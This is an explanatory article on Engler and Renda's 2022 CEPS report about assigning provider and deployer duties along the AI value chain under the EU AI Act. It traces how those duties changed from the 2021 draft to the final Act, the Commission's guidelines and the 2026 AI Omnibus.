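# Engler and Renda's 2022 report on the AI value chain and the EU AI Act

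## The 2022 report and the draft law it addressed

*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* is a policy report that Alex Engler and Andrea Renda published on 30 September 2022 through the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. It is about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a draft. Engler and Renda asked which legal duties each company should have under the Act when several companies contribute to one AI system.

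The "AI value chain" of the title is the series of steps through which organisations develop an AI system and put it into use. One company may collect the data, another train a model on it, a third build the model into a product, and a fourth use the product on its customers or staff. A law that places duties on companies for an AI system therefore has to choose one of them or divide the duties among them.

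Engler was a fellow in governance studies at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Renda led CEPS's work on regulation and the digital economy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, helped fund the study. CEPS held two workshops at which experts examined Engler and Renda's classification of value chains. The classification otherwise rests on examples of real products and companies. These show that the arrangements exist, but the report does not measure how common each one is.

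The report came out two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but much of it concerns general-purpose AI models, the kind of model on which ChatGPT runs. Engler and Renda use the term for models that companies train on especially large datasets, with a great deal of computing power, to perform many distinct tasks. Other companies can then adapt these models to their own tasks. The tasks have to differ in kind, so a face-matching model that both the police and a shop use does not count, because it performs the same task for both. Their examples included OpenAI's GPT and DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's Gato, which could perform 604 tasks. They thought "general-purpose" was a flattering name and would have preferred "multi-task", pointing out that Google's language model PaLM could not work as a film recommender, though people now routinely ask chatbots what to watch.

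### How the 2021 draft assigned duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. It banned a few practices, set demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, required disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and left the rest alone. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The Commission expected the regulated part to make up 5 to 10 per cent of the European AI market, according to *The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis* (Bogucki, Engler and colleagues, 2022), a companion CEPS paper.

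The draft classed two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first was AI in products covered by existing safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and industrial machinery. The second was AI for uses listed in an annex, including hiring, access to education, critical infrastructure and biometric identification. Whether a system fell under the list depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same software could therefore be high-risk when offered for one use and not when offered for another.

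Nearly all the duties fell on two parties. The provider was whoever developed an AI system, or had one developed, in order to sell it or put it into service under its own name. In practice, as Engler and Renda put it, this is the last company to develop the system or build it into a product before someone sells or uses it. The user was an organisation using the system in its work, such as an employer that runs CV-sorting software. (The word misleads, because it suggests an individual at a keyboard, and the final Act replaced it with "deployer".)

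The provider of a high-risk system, or high-risk provider for short, had much the heavier load. Engler and Renda abbreviate the role to PHRAIS, which they suggest pronouncing "phrase". A high-risk provider had to:

- run a risk management system and control the quality of its data;
- write technical documentation, keep records where possible and give users adequate information;
- make the system accurate and robust, and correct it if it fell short;
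- carry out a conformity assessment, a check before sale or use that the system meets the requirements, and enter the system in an EU database.

Users had to follow the instructions, keep relevant records and watch for serious incidents. Users who controlled the input data also had to make sure it was relevant to the system's purpose.

Under Article 28 of the draft, a user, importer or distributor became a provider of a high-risk system if it put its own name on the system, changed its intended purpose or made a "substantial modification", which roughly means a change that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the rules. The original company stopped being a provider if the newcomer changed the purpose or substantially modified the system, but remained one if only the name changed.

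### Why general-purpose models fell outside it

The 2021 draft did not mention general-purpose AI at all. It did not exempt such models either, and a model developer had to meet the same tests as anyone else. The trouble is that those tests almost never caught one. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm turns the model into a tool for sorting job applications, and an employer uses the tool:

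1. The laboratory has developed the model and sells it under its own name, so it is a provider. That alone brings few consequences, because the heavy duties belong only to providers of high-risk systems.
2. The laboratory offers the model for writing, summarising, translating and whatever else customers find for it. None of this is on the list of high-risk uses. Without an intended purpose on the list, the model is not high-risk, and the laboratory is not a high-risk provider.
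3. The software firm trains the model further on job applications and sells the result as a recruitment tool. Recruitment is on the list. The firm has supplied the purpose, and has probably modified the model substantially as well, so it becomes the high-risk provider and must carry out the conformity assessment.
4. Nothing then sends a duty back to the laboratory. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, said that third parties involved in the sale and supply of a system should cooperate with providers and users. Recitals do not bind by themselves.

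The outcome is the same if the laboratory keeps the model on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the software firm send text and receive text back. The laboratory's product still has no high-risk purpose, and the laboratory does not deal with the job applicants directly, so it does not trigger the disclosure rules. Engler and Renda concluded that model developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the Act's oversight.

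Engler and Renda also noticed a smaller gap at step 3. On a strict reading of Article 28, a firm that took a system that was not high-risk and put it back on the market, unmodified, for a high-risk use might not count as a high-risk provider either, which would leave the system without one. They doubted that the Commission intended this.

Engler and Renda accept much of the argument that the software firm should be responsible because it chose the risky use, but they give two reasons to worry about leaving the laboratory without duties. The software firm may be unable to meet its own duties if the laboratory documents the model badly or withholds the model itself. Leaving general-purpose models out of the law altogether could also reward companies for designing and selling them in ways that limit their own exposure and leave their customers responsible.

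### The proposals on the table in 2022

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on the text. The country holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts compromises for the others to discuss. By the time Engler and Renda wrote, two presidencies and two parliamentary committees had taken very different positions on general-purpose AI.

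Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, was the first to propose provisions on general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added an Article 52a. Under this article, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose as the Act used the term, and selling or using one would not by itself trigger any requirement, whether or not it was open source. Anyone who sold such a system under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would be the provider. Engler and Renda prefer the term "models" to the Council's "systems".

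Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the Slovenian text as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law, while Engler and Renda thought it only stated more clearly what already followed from the Commission's draft. They seem to be right about the practical result, since the laboratory in the example has no obligations under either text. But an express rule leaves less room for interpretation than a gap, and the Slovenian text would have made it difficult for a regulator or court to infer a purpose from how a developer marketed its model.

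The Parliament's two lead committees, on the internal market and on civil liberties, released their draft report on 20 April 2022. Their rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, wrote in the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022) that the law should not make exceptions for particular types of AI, "including general purpose AI". Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* notes that they proposed no special duties for it either. Providers who could not meet an obligation for objective reasons could share it with their users by agreement. The larger changes concerned users, who would have to appoint competent people to oversee high-risk systems and tell individuals when one was helping to make decisions about them. The draft would also close the small gap in Article 28.

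France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, then reversed the Slovenian approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. Any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements would apply whether or not a customer would train the model further. Developers would assess their own conformity, keep the documentation available for ten years and give downstream companies the information they needed, with protection for trade secrets.

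To deal with the missing purpose, the drafters specified that any mention of a system's intended purpose in these requirements meant its *possible* use in a high-risk system. This removes the obstacle at step 2 above. It also covers almost every general-purpose model, since it is hard to think of one that nobody could use for any of the listed purposes.

The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies (roughly, those with fewer than 250 employees and under €50 million in turnover), however capable their models. A larger developer was exempt if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses, but it had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion failed if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of statistically significant misuse on the market, it had to act. Engler and Renda point out that a developer can cut off a customer who uses its model through an API,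 but not someone who has downloaded the model. They also feared that companies would avoid the requirements by selling single-task models instead. Their more fundamental objection was that a developer cannot foresee, let alone document, every way customers will use its model.

### The thesis and the recommendations

Engler and Renda mainly argue that the Commission wrote the draft for a linear value chain, in which one provider builds a finished system and passes it to a user, and that the market often works differently. Their companion paper with Bogucki and colleagues sums up the draft's logic as "one AI system – one risk – one user". Engler and Renda describe seven common arrangements, from a company that builds a system for itself to one that assembles a product out of several other companies' models. In some of these, it is unclear who the high-risk provider is. In others, the provider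 is easy to identify but cannot meet the draft's requirements because another company holds the model or the data.

The European Parliament committees had already written five months earlier that the value chain "is not always linear", citing concerns from industry. Article 28 shows that the Commission had also thought about systems changing hands. Engler and Renda went further by taking the arrangements one at a time and asking where the duties would fall in each.

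Engler and Renda judge the result by a standard from the economics of law, which they credit to Guido Calabresi's 1970 work. It puts the duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. For AI, this may not be a single company. A developer can know its model thoroughly but know little about the setting in which a customer uses it. The customer knows that setting and can monitor it, but may not know how the model works. Engler and Renda argue that when knowledge is split like this, the law has to divide the duties and get the companies to share information.

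The six recommendations follow from that:

1. Discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models that they can reach only through an API.
2. Introduce "soft commitments" for model developers, such as a voluntary code of conduct.
3. Discourage, for high-risk uses, software that comes with code for training a model but without the data or a trained model.
4. Exempt the act of placing free and open-source AI online.
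5. Clarify who the high-risk provider is in common business arrangements.
6. Adopt the Parliament committees' new duties for users.

### From the draft to the law in force

The law changed a good deal after the report, and the EU has since postponed part of it. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

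The delay has turned the situation of 2022 around for the time being. Under the Commission's draft, the software firm in the example would have carried the duties and the laboratory almost none. As of December 2026 the laboratory has binding duties that the Commission can enforce, while the software firm is still waiting for the high-risk rules to apply. The main dates are these:

- **December 2022:** The Council approved its negotiating position, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). It included duties for general-purpose AI systems.
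- **June 2023:** Parliament adopted its own amendments. A Council of the EU note from the final negotiations describes a separate article on "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models.
- **12 July 2024:** The EU published the final Act, with a chapter on general-purpose AI models. It entered into force on 1 August.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* records. Model developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their binding duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025.
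- **27 July 2026:** The AI Omnibus entered into force, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports.
- **2 August 2026:** Enforcement of the rules for model developers began.
- **2 December 2027:** The high-risk rules will apply to systems for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** The high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

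## Which company counts as the provider

Engler and Renda sorted AI value chains into seven common arrangements and asked which company in each would be the high-risk provider under the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Their table assumes that every use is high-risk, although some of their examples, such as Amazon's voice assistant, would not normally be.

| Arrangement | Example | High-risk provider under the 2021 draft |
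|---|---|---|
| Internal development | A warehouse company builds and runs a system that allocates tasks to its staff | The company itself |
| Contracting | A contractor builds fraud detection into a bank's software | The bank |
| Restricted access | A company sells face recognition through an app or API | The vendor, but the customer if it builds a high-risk tool on a general-purpose model |
| Software with AI code | A vendor sells tuition-pricing software that trains a model on each college's own data | Probably the vendor, but the college if adding data is a substantial modification |
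| Learning systems | Amazon's Alexa adapts to its users' voices | The vendor, unless the buyer's data modify the system substantially |
| Fine-tuning | A second company retrains a general chatbot on insurance information | The second company if the original was not high-risk; otherwise the first, and possibly both |
| Integration | A company combines models for video, sound and typing into exam-monitoring software | The integrator; makers of high-risk components are also providers of what they sell |

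Contracting is more awkward than the table suggests. The contractor may write the entire fraud-detection system but neither markets nor uses it, so the bank takes on the provider's duties for software it may not fully understand. Engler and Renda feared that developers would offer systems as contract work to avoid the Act. They also list contracting among the arrangements where the provider's identity is most ambiguous. This is odd, because on their own reading the client is plainly the provider, and the doubt is about whether it can carry out the provider's duties.

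It is unclear whether a vendor that sells software with AI code is the provider. The college's software cannot produce any output until the college loads its data, and the draft Act defined an AI system partly by its outputs, so the vendor could argue that it had not yet made an AI system. Engler and Renda thought the vendor was still the provider under the more straightforward reading.

Engler and Renda admit that their classification is probably incomplete. OpenAI, for example, had begun to let customers fine-tune a model through its API, which falls somewhere between restricted access and fine-tuning. Many companies also work in several of these ways at once, and the classification leaves out firms that sell testing or compliance services. Engler and Renda also exclude companies that collect and prepare data, because the draft never placed duties on them directly. Instead, the high-risk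 provider is responsible for the data and has to secure the supplier's help by contract. This reasoning is slightly circular, because the study is meant to test the law against the market, and a supplier without duties is the kind of gap that such a test should reveal.

### How the role changed hands in the draft

Under Article 28 of the draft AI Act, a company that rebranded or changed someone else's system could become its provider. Suppose a vendor assesses a CV-ranking system and enters it in the EU database, and a retailer then retrains it. If the retraining is a substantial modification, the retailer must carry out a new conformity assessment and the vendor stops being the provider. Engler and Renda presumed that the vendor lost this status only for the retailer's version, but the draft did not specify this.

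The draft's weak point was that it let the original provider set out, in its own conformity assessment, which later changes would count as substantial. Engler and Renda observe that this gives the vendor "some leeway" over when its customers take on its duties. A vendor of a learning system could declare even modest changes substantial, and so avoid responsibility for how the system changed once a buyer was using it. But vendors may have a commercial reason not to do this. Engler and Renda expect vendors of software with AI code to want to remain the only provider, because customers who faced a conformity assessment of their own might not buy.

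During its Council presidency, France instead proposed deleting Article 28 and treating a substantially modified system as a new one, so that the original company would remain the provider of the original system.

### Article 25 and the fifth recommendation

In recommendation 5, Engler and Renda asked lawmakers to use the Act to discuss the common business arrangements and state who would usually be the provider in each. They also wanted the future AI Board, a body of national representatives, to issue guidance as these arrangements changed.

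The final Act does not go through the arrangements. Its Article 25(1) instead sets out three ways of becoming the provider, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use, unless a contract allocates the duties differently;
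- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these closes the small gap in the 2021 draft, because it requires no technical change. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. A company builds a recruiting tool by sending job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose chat system through an API, along with a carefully written prompt. The company doesn't change the model, but it counts as the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the system the purpose of recruiting.

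Under Article 25(2), the original company stops being the provider of that specific system in all three cases, but it generally has to help the new provider. Under the draft, a change of name alone would have left the system with two providers.

The vendor still has some leeway over which changes turn a customer into a provider. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make that assessment. If a vendor assesses its CV-ranking system for many kinds of job and for regular retraining, it does more work at the start, but its customers can then retrain the system or use it for those jobs without becoming providers. A narrow assessment takes the vendor less work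 but leaves customers more likely to become providers when they make changes.

The Commission's draft guidelines could also change which company counts as the provider, even before a customer uses the system. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk from the outset. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples or marketing promoted them. This approach is close to the French proposal of May 2022, which Engler and Renda criticised because no developer can foresee every use. The approach in the guidelines applies to finished systems, such as chat assistants, not to the underlying models. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission issued this version for consultation.

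### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The final Act has a second kind of provider, the provider of a general-purpose AI model, with separate duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model might therefore become the provider of a model, the provider of a high-risk system, both or neither. The Act does not specify how much modification makes a company the provider of a model, so the European Commission proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

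Under that test, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The threshold is relative because the same retraining takes more computation on a larger model.

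If a laboratory trained a model with 6×10²⁴ operations, the cutoff for a company that modifies it to count as a model provider is a third of that, or 2×10²⁴. A hiring firm that fine-tunes the model on job applications with 10²¹ operations uses one two-thousandth of the cutoff, so it is not a model provider. But if the firm builds a system for sorting job applicants and sells it under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much computation it used.

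If the firm does not know how much computation the laboratory used and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed cutoff instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3×10²²) for a model without systemic risk and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with it. The hiring firm is still well below either cutoff. But a company that spends 10²³ operations on the same model is far under the cutoff if it knows the laboratory's figure and over it if it does not, so its legal status can depend on what the laboratory discloses.

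The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines do not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. Three rounds of 10²⁴ operations would each stay below the cutoff in the example, but together they would exceed it. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the computation that went into training the original model, and it describes the test as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission tells companies that they become model providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their documentation then has to cover only the modification. Computation is a rough measure of change, because a company might use very little of it to retrain a model to ignore its safety training. The guidelines call the one-third figure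 indicative, so such a company could still count as a provider, but the FAQ presents the figure as the rule.

The guidelines also cover fine-tuning through an API, the case that did not fit Engler and Renda's classification. The European Commission would decide case by case who has modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the hiring firm uploads its data and the laboratory trains and keeps the resulting model, the laboratory may well count as having modified the model. The firm would still be the provider of the recruitment tool, which is a high-risk system.

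### Arrangements that are still unclear

If one company develops a model on behalf of another, and the client places it on the market, the European Commission now regards the client as the provider. But if a developer makes its own model available to a client for the first time, the developer is the provider. These two cases can look alike. For example, a contractor that adapts much the same fraud-detection system for ten banks is doing something between bespoke work and selling a product, and the Commission's guidelines leave such situations to case-by-case assessment.

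Ordinary updates are harder. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it staff performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video interviews, it has probably modified the system substantially. It is much less clear what happens if the retailer:

- uses the system for all its vacancies;
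- retrains it on the past year's applications, with slightly different results across demographic groups;
- changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings.

The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Schnurr wants the rules to exclude routine updates, and suggests a periodic check on whether small changes have added up to a large one. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from a lenient reading of the rules, but the periodic check would work against their interests. Schnurr also warns of the check's cost.

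Some companies may become providers without deciding to. For example, an employer might give all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and people in the personnel department might start using it to summarise and compare CVs, while still ranking the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the employer a high-risk provider. A low threshold would turn many ordinary chatbot users into providers, while a high one would let AI influence hiring without the safeguards the Act requires of recruitment software.

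Systems that feed into one another cause a different problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other vendors' systems use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor then updates its system as planned, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. Nobody has substantially modified any system, yet the overall risk has changed. For their integration type, Engler and Renda assumed that a company would combine the parts and put the result on the market, but this hospital has only connected products it bought separately.

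An AI agent can plan a task, call on other models and tools, and end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. Engler and Renda mentioned an early relative of these agents, "Socratic models", in which one AI system chooses which of several others should handle an input, but they still treated the company assembling the parts as the one that sets the purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25(1) "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems extend to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to establish whether the combination is high-risk, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the provider is the model's developer, the agent's vendor or the company running the agent.

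The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission was still preparing the value chain guidelines when it published the draft on high-risk systems in May 2026. Much of what Engler and Renda wanted from recommendation 5 therefore depends on guidance rather than on the Act.

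### More duties for users

Engler and Renda's sixth recommendation was to adopt the Parliament committees' proposals that users inform the people affected and provide competent oversight. An employer, for example, knows who its applicants are and can contact them, while the company that made the software usually cannot. The employer may not understand the software well, so Engler and Renda thought that requiring human oversight was not enough unless the person overseeing it also had to be well informed.

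The final Act includes both proposals. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Deployers that use a system from the high-risk list to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. These duties will take effect when the postponed high-risk rules do.

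Engler and Renda also suggested that users might offer a right to redress. Article 86 of the Act partly provides this. It lets people who are significantly affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but it does not entitle them to a different decision.

Article 27 goes beyond the recommendation by requiring some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants must carry out an assessment, but an ordinary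 private employer that uses software to sort CVs does not have to.

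## Whether the responsible company can examine the model

A company can be the provider of a high-risk system and still know little about the model inside it. In the recruitment example, the laboratory and the software firm each have only part of the relevant knowledge, which makes it hard to identify the "cheapest cost avoider".

Calabresi's standard comes from accident law, where a party that must bear the cost of an accident has a reason to take precautions. Engler and Renda apply it to duties that companies must meet before any accident happens. They ask separately where in the value chain a risk is easiest to detect and who is best placed to reduce it. For example, the laboratory might be the first to notice invented facts in its model's output, but only the software firm can arrange for a person to check each rejection.

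Which company should fix a fault also depends on how many companies share the risk. Suppose a model marks down CVs that mention a career break. The laboratory could find and correct this for €100,000, while a firm building a recruitment tool could filter it out for €10,000. If only one firm uses the model for recruitment, that firm is the cheapest cost avoider. But fifty firms would spend €500,000 between them on the same fault, so in that case the laboratory should fix it.

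Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a similar point in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that a developer can more reliably prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data than dozens of customers with overlapping safeguards can. But they add that a developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only after customers connect the model to their own tools.

### The case against API access

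Engler and Renda's argument for their first recommendation, which was to discourage API access for high-risk uses, runs as follows:

1. A high-risk provider has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements, and has to keep monitoring the system after sale.
2. This takes extensive testing, and sometimes changes to the model.
3. A firm with only API access cannot inspect the model and can barely alter it. It also pays for every test, because developers charge by the amount of data, and it may face a cap on the number of requests.
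4. The firm will therefore find compliance "very difficult, and at times functionally impossible".

Engler and Renda wanted the Act to make clear that firms building in this way take on a serious regulatory risk, but they did not want to ban the practice. They suggested two remedies. Lawmakers could require model developers to collaborate actively with downstream developers, both during the conformity assessment and after sale, when someone has to monitor the model's behaviour and intervene if necessary. Or lawmakers could encourage model developers to sell or hand over the model object, with extensive documentation of the data and the development process. Guidance could specify what the documentation should contain, so that buyers would know what to ask for.

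### What a firm can test through an API

The third step is weaker than it looks. Engler and Renda list several methods that an API customer is unlikely to be able to use effectively, including red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), pruning (removing parts of it) and measuring its performance in a particular setting. Pruning requires the model object, but red teaming and measuring performance mostly require inputs and outputs, which an API provides.

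Cost is also less of an obstacle than they suggest. The software firm could test whether its tool treats men and women alike by making two versions of each of 10,000 CVs, differing only in the first name, and comparing the scores. At 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per version, the test would use 40 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million, that would cost $120, or about $6,200 a year if the firm repeated it every week.

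Retraining is no longer a clear dividing line either. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes cloud services on which customers fine-tune a general-purpose model with their own data. Customers may then leave the new model with the cloud company, move it to another cloud company or run it on their own machines.

How much the model object would help depends on the requirement. Schnurr goes through the high-risk requirements and asks what a provider would need from its suppliers for each. Combined with Engler and Renda's description of the model object, his analysis suggests this comparison:

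| Requirement | Through an API | With the model object |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | The firm can test the finished system, but may not find out why it fails | It can also examine and alter the model |
| Data governance | The firm relies on what the developer discloses about the training data | The same, because the model object does not include the dataset |
| Record-keeping | The firm can record its own requests, but typically cannot see the developer's logs | It runs the model and can keep all the logs |
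| Monitoring after sale | The developer can correct faults centrally, but may also change a model the firm has already tested | The model stays as tested, but the firm has to hear about new faults and install the corrections |

Handing over the model would solve the problem of logs and make faults easier to trace, but it would do little about training data. The firm needs good documentation of that data whether or not it receives the model.

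Engler and Renda's fourth step is still a prediction, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They give no example of a company that tried to meet the requirements through an API and failed, and they could hardly have done so in 2022, when the Act was a draft.

### Software that comes without a trained model

Recommendation 3 applies the same reasoning to software with AI code, such as the tuition-pricing software that trains a model on each college's data. Neither the vendor nor the college can evaluate the whole system. The vendor controls the code but may never see the data, while the college has the data but cannot change the code or the resulting model and may not be able to examine them.

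The Parliament committees had proposed that a vendor could pass its data duties to the customer by contract when only the customer had access to the data. Engler and Renda reply that this moves the responsibility without giving either company the access it lacks. They wanted the Act to state that non-compliance is more likely under this arrangement, and under any other in which no single company can evaluate the whole system.

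Engler and Renda's alternatives are software that customers can customise much more freely, or contract work. But they also worry that a contractor's client ends up responsible for a system it may not understand. Contract work could also be expensive for small businesses, which they acknowledge use off-the-shelf software more often because it is cheaper. A less drastic solution would be for the vendor to supply tests that each college runs on its own trained model.

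The final Act has no special rule against software with AI code, and the committees' provision on data contracts is not in it.

### Engler's case for handing over the model

Six weeks after the report encouraged developers to transfer their models, Engler (2022) proposed requiring them to do so in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education, finance or any other high-risk use would have to transfer the model object, along with documentation of the data and training. The rule would apply to every pre-trained model, so lawmakers would not have to define general-purpose AI. The downstream developer could then test the model without limit inside its own product and "fully bear responsibility" for it, so lawmakers would not need to divide the duties between the two developers.

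This solution assumes that a company that holds a model can understand it. A small recruitment firm may lack the staff and hardware to examine a very large one. Engler and Renda themselves note that a model needing massive hardware can be difficult to train or adapt even if its developer shares much of it. In the career-break example, fifty firms would each be fully responsible for finding a fault that the laboratory could have corrected once.

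Engler expected developers to object that they would lose control of their intellectual property and a continuing source of income. He did not think this was a good enough reason when so much was at stake for the people affected. But developers could respond by refusing to sell for high-risk uses. Schnurr fears that even uncertain or excessive duties to share information could lead them to do this, and points out that AI can also do a great deal of good in high-risk fields such as medicine. A duty to hand over the model itself would give developers a much stronger reason to refuse such sales.

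Each copy also creates another chance for someone to steal or leak the model. If a laboratory gave its model to 100 firms, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63 per cent. The laboratory could not recover a leaked copy. By handing out copies, it would also lose the power to cut off an abusive customer. Engler and Renda mention that APIs preserve this power when discussing the French proposal, but do not weigh it in their first recommendation.

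Engler accepted part of this. He used the term "proliferation harms" for misuse that happens because models are easy to obtain, such as pornographic deepfakes, harassment and disinformation. He conceded that his proposal "probably makes them mildly worse". He thought that no rule about models could prevent these harms, and that governments should deal with them through content moderation and laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act.

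"Mildly" was a fair description in 2022, when anyone could already download the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it is harder to defend for the most capable models of 2026. Under the Code of Practice, developers should assess whether these models could contribute to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and content moderation does not help much with those. Engler's proposal is more persuasive for smaller models, which are less dangerous if they leak and easier for a buyer to run and test.

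A firm that wants to hold the model itself can also choose one whose weights are public. In another CERRE paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) observe that such models have multiplied. This makes compulsory transfer less necessary, though the firm may have to accept a less capable model.

### Whether the law should prefer one arrangement

Meyers and his co-authors oppose preferences like those in recommendations 1 and 3. They propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that regulation should not favour one technical or organisational arrangement over another unless a higher goal, such as accountability, clearly justifies it. They argue that value chains change quickly. In the extreme case, a chain exists only for a single request, because the system selects which outside services to call after the user makes the request.

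Amazon, Microsoft, TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT gave the project support or input. Amazon and Microsoft both run cloud platforms that sell access to other companies' models, so they would benefit from a rule against discouraging API access.

Engler and Renda could reply that the exception for accountability covers their case, since they object that API access leaves a company accountable for something it cannot examine. The dispute therefore depends on how much a firm can learn through an API with the developer's help. The two sides make similar recommendations about collaboration after sale. Meyers and colleagues accept that one company should have the main responsibility before a product reaches the market, because this avoids duplicate checks. Once it is on the market, they want every company in the chain to make sure the others have the information they need to deal with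 unexpected harm.

### What the final Act requires

The final Act requires developers to share information and sometimes to provide "technical access", but it doesn't specify whether that means a test account, a set of logs or the weights. It doesn't discourage API access or require developers to transfer their models.

**Article 53(1)(b)** covers every general-purpose model, whether or not anyone uses it for a high-risk purpose, with an exemption for some open-source models. The developer must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, the documentation has to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

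- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the rules on acceptable use, and the licence;
- the architecture, the number of parameters and the formats of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it.

This list does not include test results. Article 53(1)(a), which Better Regulation reproduces, requires the results of the model's evaluation to go in separate documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. A developer may still have to tell customers something about performance, since a model's limitations are hard to understand otherwise, but the developer has some room to decide how much.

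The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. It includes a Model Documentation Form that shows which items are for downstream developers and which are only for the authorities. Developers that sign the chapter promise to answer downstream developers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for high-risk providers, but expects them to need more because it was designed for all general-purpose models.

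Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help a company that has taken over its role. The AI Omnibus specified what this help includes. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This duty is close to Engler and Renda's first remedy, but it does not expressly require collaboration for as long as the system is in use.

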